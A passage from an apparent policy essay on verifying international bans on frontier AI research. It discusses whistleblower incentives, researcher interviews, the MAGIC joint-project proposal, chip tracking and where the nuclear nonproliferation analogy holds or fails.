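Research is harder to find than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and finding out means paying for the large one. A hidden group with a few servers could probably keep producing ideas for years, but it would need access to a much bigger site to learn which ones work at scale.

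### What interviews and whistleblowers add

Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check whether anyone is doing banned AI research, eight of them aimed at secret projects. Among the eight, he ranks whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence gathering on known suspects and the search for unknown ones, then interviews with researchers and officials. He ranks lie detectors seventh because scientists have not shown that they work reliably. The order is his informal judgement of costs and benefits, and nobody has tested it.

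Scher focuses first on people partly because AI research leaves little else to find. Secret weapons programs need unusual materials and industrial plants, but in AI only the chips and data centres are physically conspicuous. He also thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced work. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could realistically interview a few hundred people every year and notice if one of them had disappeared.

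When scientists disappear from view, it can be a clue to a secret project. In 1942 Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he took this as a sign that they were working on a bomb. But no one could have worked out from Wang Ganchang's long absence from public view where he was or how far China's bomb had got.

Interviews have worked best when investigators already suspected the person, as with Klaus Fuchs, though Theodore Hall was also a suspect and admitted nothing. Routine interviews of people not under suspicion would probably produce fewer confessions. They might still be useful, because a government planning a secret project would have to assume that one of its researchers would reveal something.

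To encourage whistleblowers, Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But most of those informants reported on companies, which can fire people but not imprison them. Someone inside a secret state project would risk far more, and their relatives might too, so Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

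The MIRI draft would make such protection a treaty obligation. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten anyone who reported a violation in good faith, and confidentiality agreements could not stop people from reporting. Informants could go to an international body, anonymously if they wished. Frits Veerman had no such protection when he tried to warn about Khan. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but worry that governments would see this as bribing people to betray their countries.

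These methods depend on people who know about the project and might talk. AI systems already do much of the research at the leading companies, and Scher expects them to do more of it by the time any treaty takes effect. A hidden project might then need only a few dozen people, and the models it used would lack human motives for informing, such as protecting family or seeking asylum. Scher points out that governments could at least monitor AI systems closely without the legal and moral objections to monitoring people the same way.

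### What the proposals say about staff who leave

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international institution that would do all the world's advanced AI research. Its members would ban everyone else from large training runs. Staff would go through strict background checks, work in separate compartments and accept monitoring of their private lives. They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would bar them from working on similar AI projects after they left. A related proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would have MAGIC hire talented researchers from around the world, with security clearances and tight rules on access.

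The MAGIC paper argues that "with sufficient motivation and resources, secret information can stay secret." Its example is the Manhattan Project, which the American military kept secret until 1946 although some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The example is poor because the project kept its secrets from the American public but not from the Soviet Union. An equally secure AI project would lose its most valuable ideas to any government that tried hard enough to get them.

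The threat of prison also works only where a court can reach the person, and no Dutch court could reach Khan in Pakistan. A non-compete clause is even harder to enforce, since a former employee can use general skill without taking any secret. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how long their clause would last or whether MAGIC would pay people while it applied. Without pay, a former employee could be unable to earn a living from the only work he was good at, and might be more willing to consider a job offer from a government.

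Scher and colleagues instead propose a treaty that would halt the most advanced research, so many researchers would have to stop their work. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the researcher's own government could watch for misconduct. The officials would also monitor where these people worked and place auditors in companies that had done such research before. The draft treaty would forbid member states to teach, fund or host prohibited research, so a government could not claim innocence because its scientists were working on chips in another country.

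The draft leaves penalties to national law but says they must be enough to deter people. A footnote suggests that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The draft also says financial incentives could help researchers who lost their jobs because of the treaty, and cites the Moscow science centre's grants.

If the interviews raised suspicions, a member could ask for a surprise inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look bad, but it would not reveal what was inside the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no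 right to refuse a surprise inspection, though Scher notes that no member has ever asked for one.

In his 2026 paper, Scher also proposes that people with rare skills declare themselves to the inspectors and accept monitoring software on their work devices. The software could report possible violations without showing inspectors everything the person did. He expects that making the research illegal would cut the total effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, mainly because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects, though he calls the figure speculative.

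Other groups have paid less attention to departing researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Five include protection for whistleblowers and four include interviews or other human sources, but only two, both of which Scher helped to write, would monitor where researchers work.

### Whether a joint project makes a hidden rival more likely

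A joint AI project would bring the field's best ideas together, and researchers from many countries would learn them. Some of those researchers would eventually go home, and their governments might want to use what they knew, as the British and French governments did after the Second World War.

A further problem is that a departing researcher's knowledge would keep its value if the joint project were the only one allowed to advance. Today an insight loses value because competitors discover it for themselves within months, but if the treaty worked, nobody outside the project would be making those discoveries. Suppose the project had worked for two years while everyone else made no progress. If its methods improved sixfold each year, someone who knew all of them could cut the training run in the example by a factor of 36, to about 2,200 chips and 3 MW. That is less power than Union Carbide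 expected a small centrifuge plant to use, and well below the size at which other governments could count on finding it.

This probably exaggerates what one person could take. A single cautious project would probably not improve its methods as fast as an industry of competing companies, and no employee would know everything. At a threefold rate, the hidden project would still need about 9,000 chips after the same two years. At the sixfold rate, it would need about 13,000 if the departing researcher knew half of the improvements. Either number would be much harder to hide than 2,200, though not impossible. Compartments would help more here than they did at Los Alamos, because a large AI project could divide its improvements among many teams. They would also slow the work and make mistakes harder to notice.

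The case for a joint project is that a departing researcher would have fewer places to go. MAGIC's members would stop anyone else from using large numbers of chips for training, and would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. A researcher who left with a valuable idea might then find no employer able to try it, whereas today several rich companies could use it immediately. A treaty that tracked new chips from the factory would also make hidden sites easier to find over time. Inspectors would still have to find the chips that existed when the treaty began, but any new chip that went missing would leave a gap in the records.

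Membership is another difficulty because, as Hausenloy and colleagues admit, letting everyone in makes a project less secure. They suggest that many countries could join the ban and share the benefits while only a few took part in the most advanced research. Fewer people could then take secrets home, but the excluded governments could also have a reason to work in secret. According to research cited by Hatz, Moscow rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. A country asked to give up advanced AI while others developed it might see MAGIC the same way.

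Whether a joint project makes a hidden rival more or less likely depends mostly on how well governments can track AI chips. If they could track nearly all of them, departing researchers would find it hard to use their knowledge, and a joint project would probably make a hidden rival less likely. If they lost track of a few tens of thousands, they would have spent years training people who could use those chips very well. A complete halt, as MIRI proposes, avoids part of this problem because it produces no new secrets for anyone to take. But it would leave thousands of people who already know how to train leading models with no lawful way to use that skill at the frontier.

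### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. One difference is that AI is mainly a commercial technology. Companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, and governments produced two. A country that enriches uranium far beyond the level used in power stations raises suspicion, but large data centres are normal businesses in many countries, so inspectors who find one still have to work out what it is for. The same model can help a company write emails or help someone spread disinformation, so inspectors cannot separate civilian from military use as clearly as they can separate reactor fuel from bomb material.

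Fuchs and Khan needed a government because nobody else could use what they knew, but an AI researcher can openly sell a company the same skills a hidden project would need. A government can also build up chips and staff for ordinary commercial reasons before it decides to hide anything. A country with a large AI industry would avoid the delay the Soviet Union faced because it first had to create a nuclear industry.

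The second difference is copying, and here the critics have a strong case. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the finished model for others at almost no cost. Klyman and Piliero add that users can remove a model's safeguards easily and cheaply, so even a careful developer cannot guarantee much once others have the weights. Hatz notes that researchers who favour chip controls also accept this point, because leaked weights could defeat controls meant to stop people from training models. Estimates of the time a carrier saves, such as one to two years for the Soviet bomb, are therefore a bad guide to the theft of weights but a better guide to cases where someone leaves with ideas, because the receiving country still has to train the model itself.

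The lack of a scarce ore weakens the comparison less than it seems to. AI needs no rare mineral that a few governments could buy up, and its software can be anywhere, but it does need advanced chips, which are even harder to make than enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero themselves regard this need for chips as the one important similarity. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The uranium supply was never that concentrated, and Western control of the best ore did not stop the Soviet bomb.

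Chips are harder to find once they have left the factory, since they give off no radiation and millions are already in use. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz reviews, still argues that governments could make AI agreements about as easy to check as some nuclear ones if they focus on hardware and develop the methods in time. A country can store enriched uranium for decades, but AI chips usually wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a hidden project would have to get more from the same few factories to keep up.
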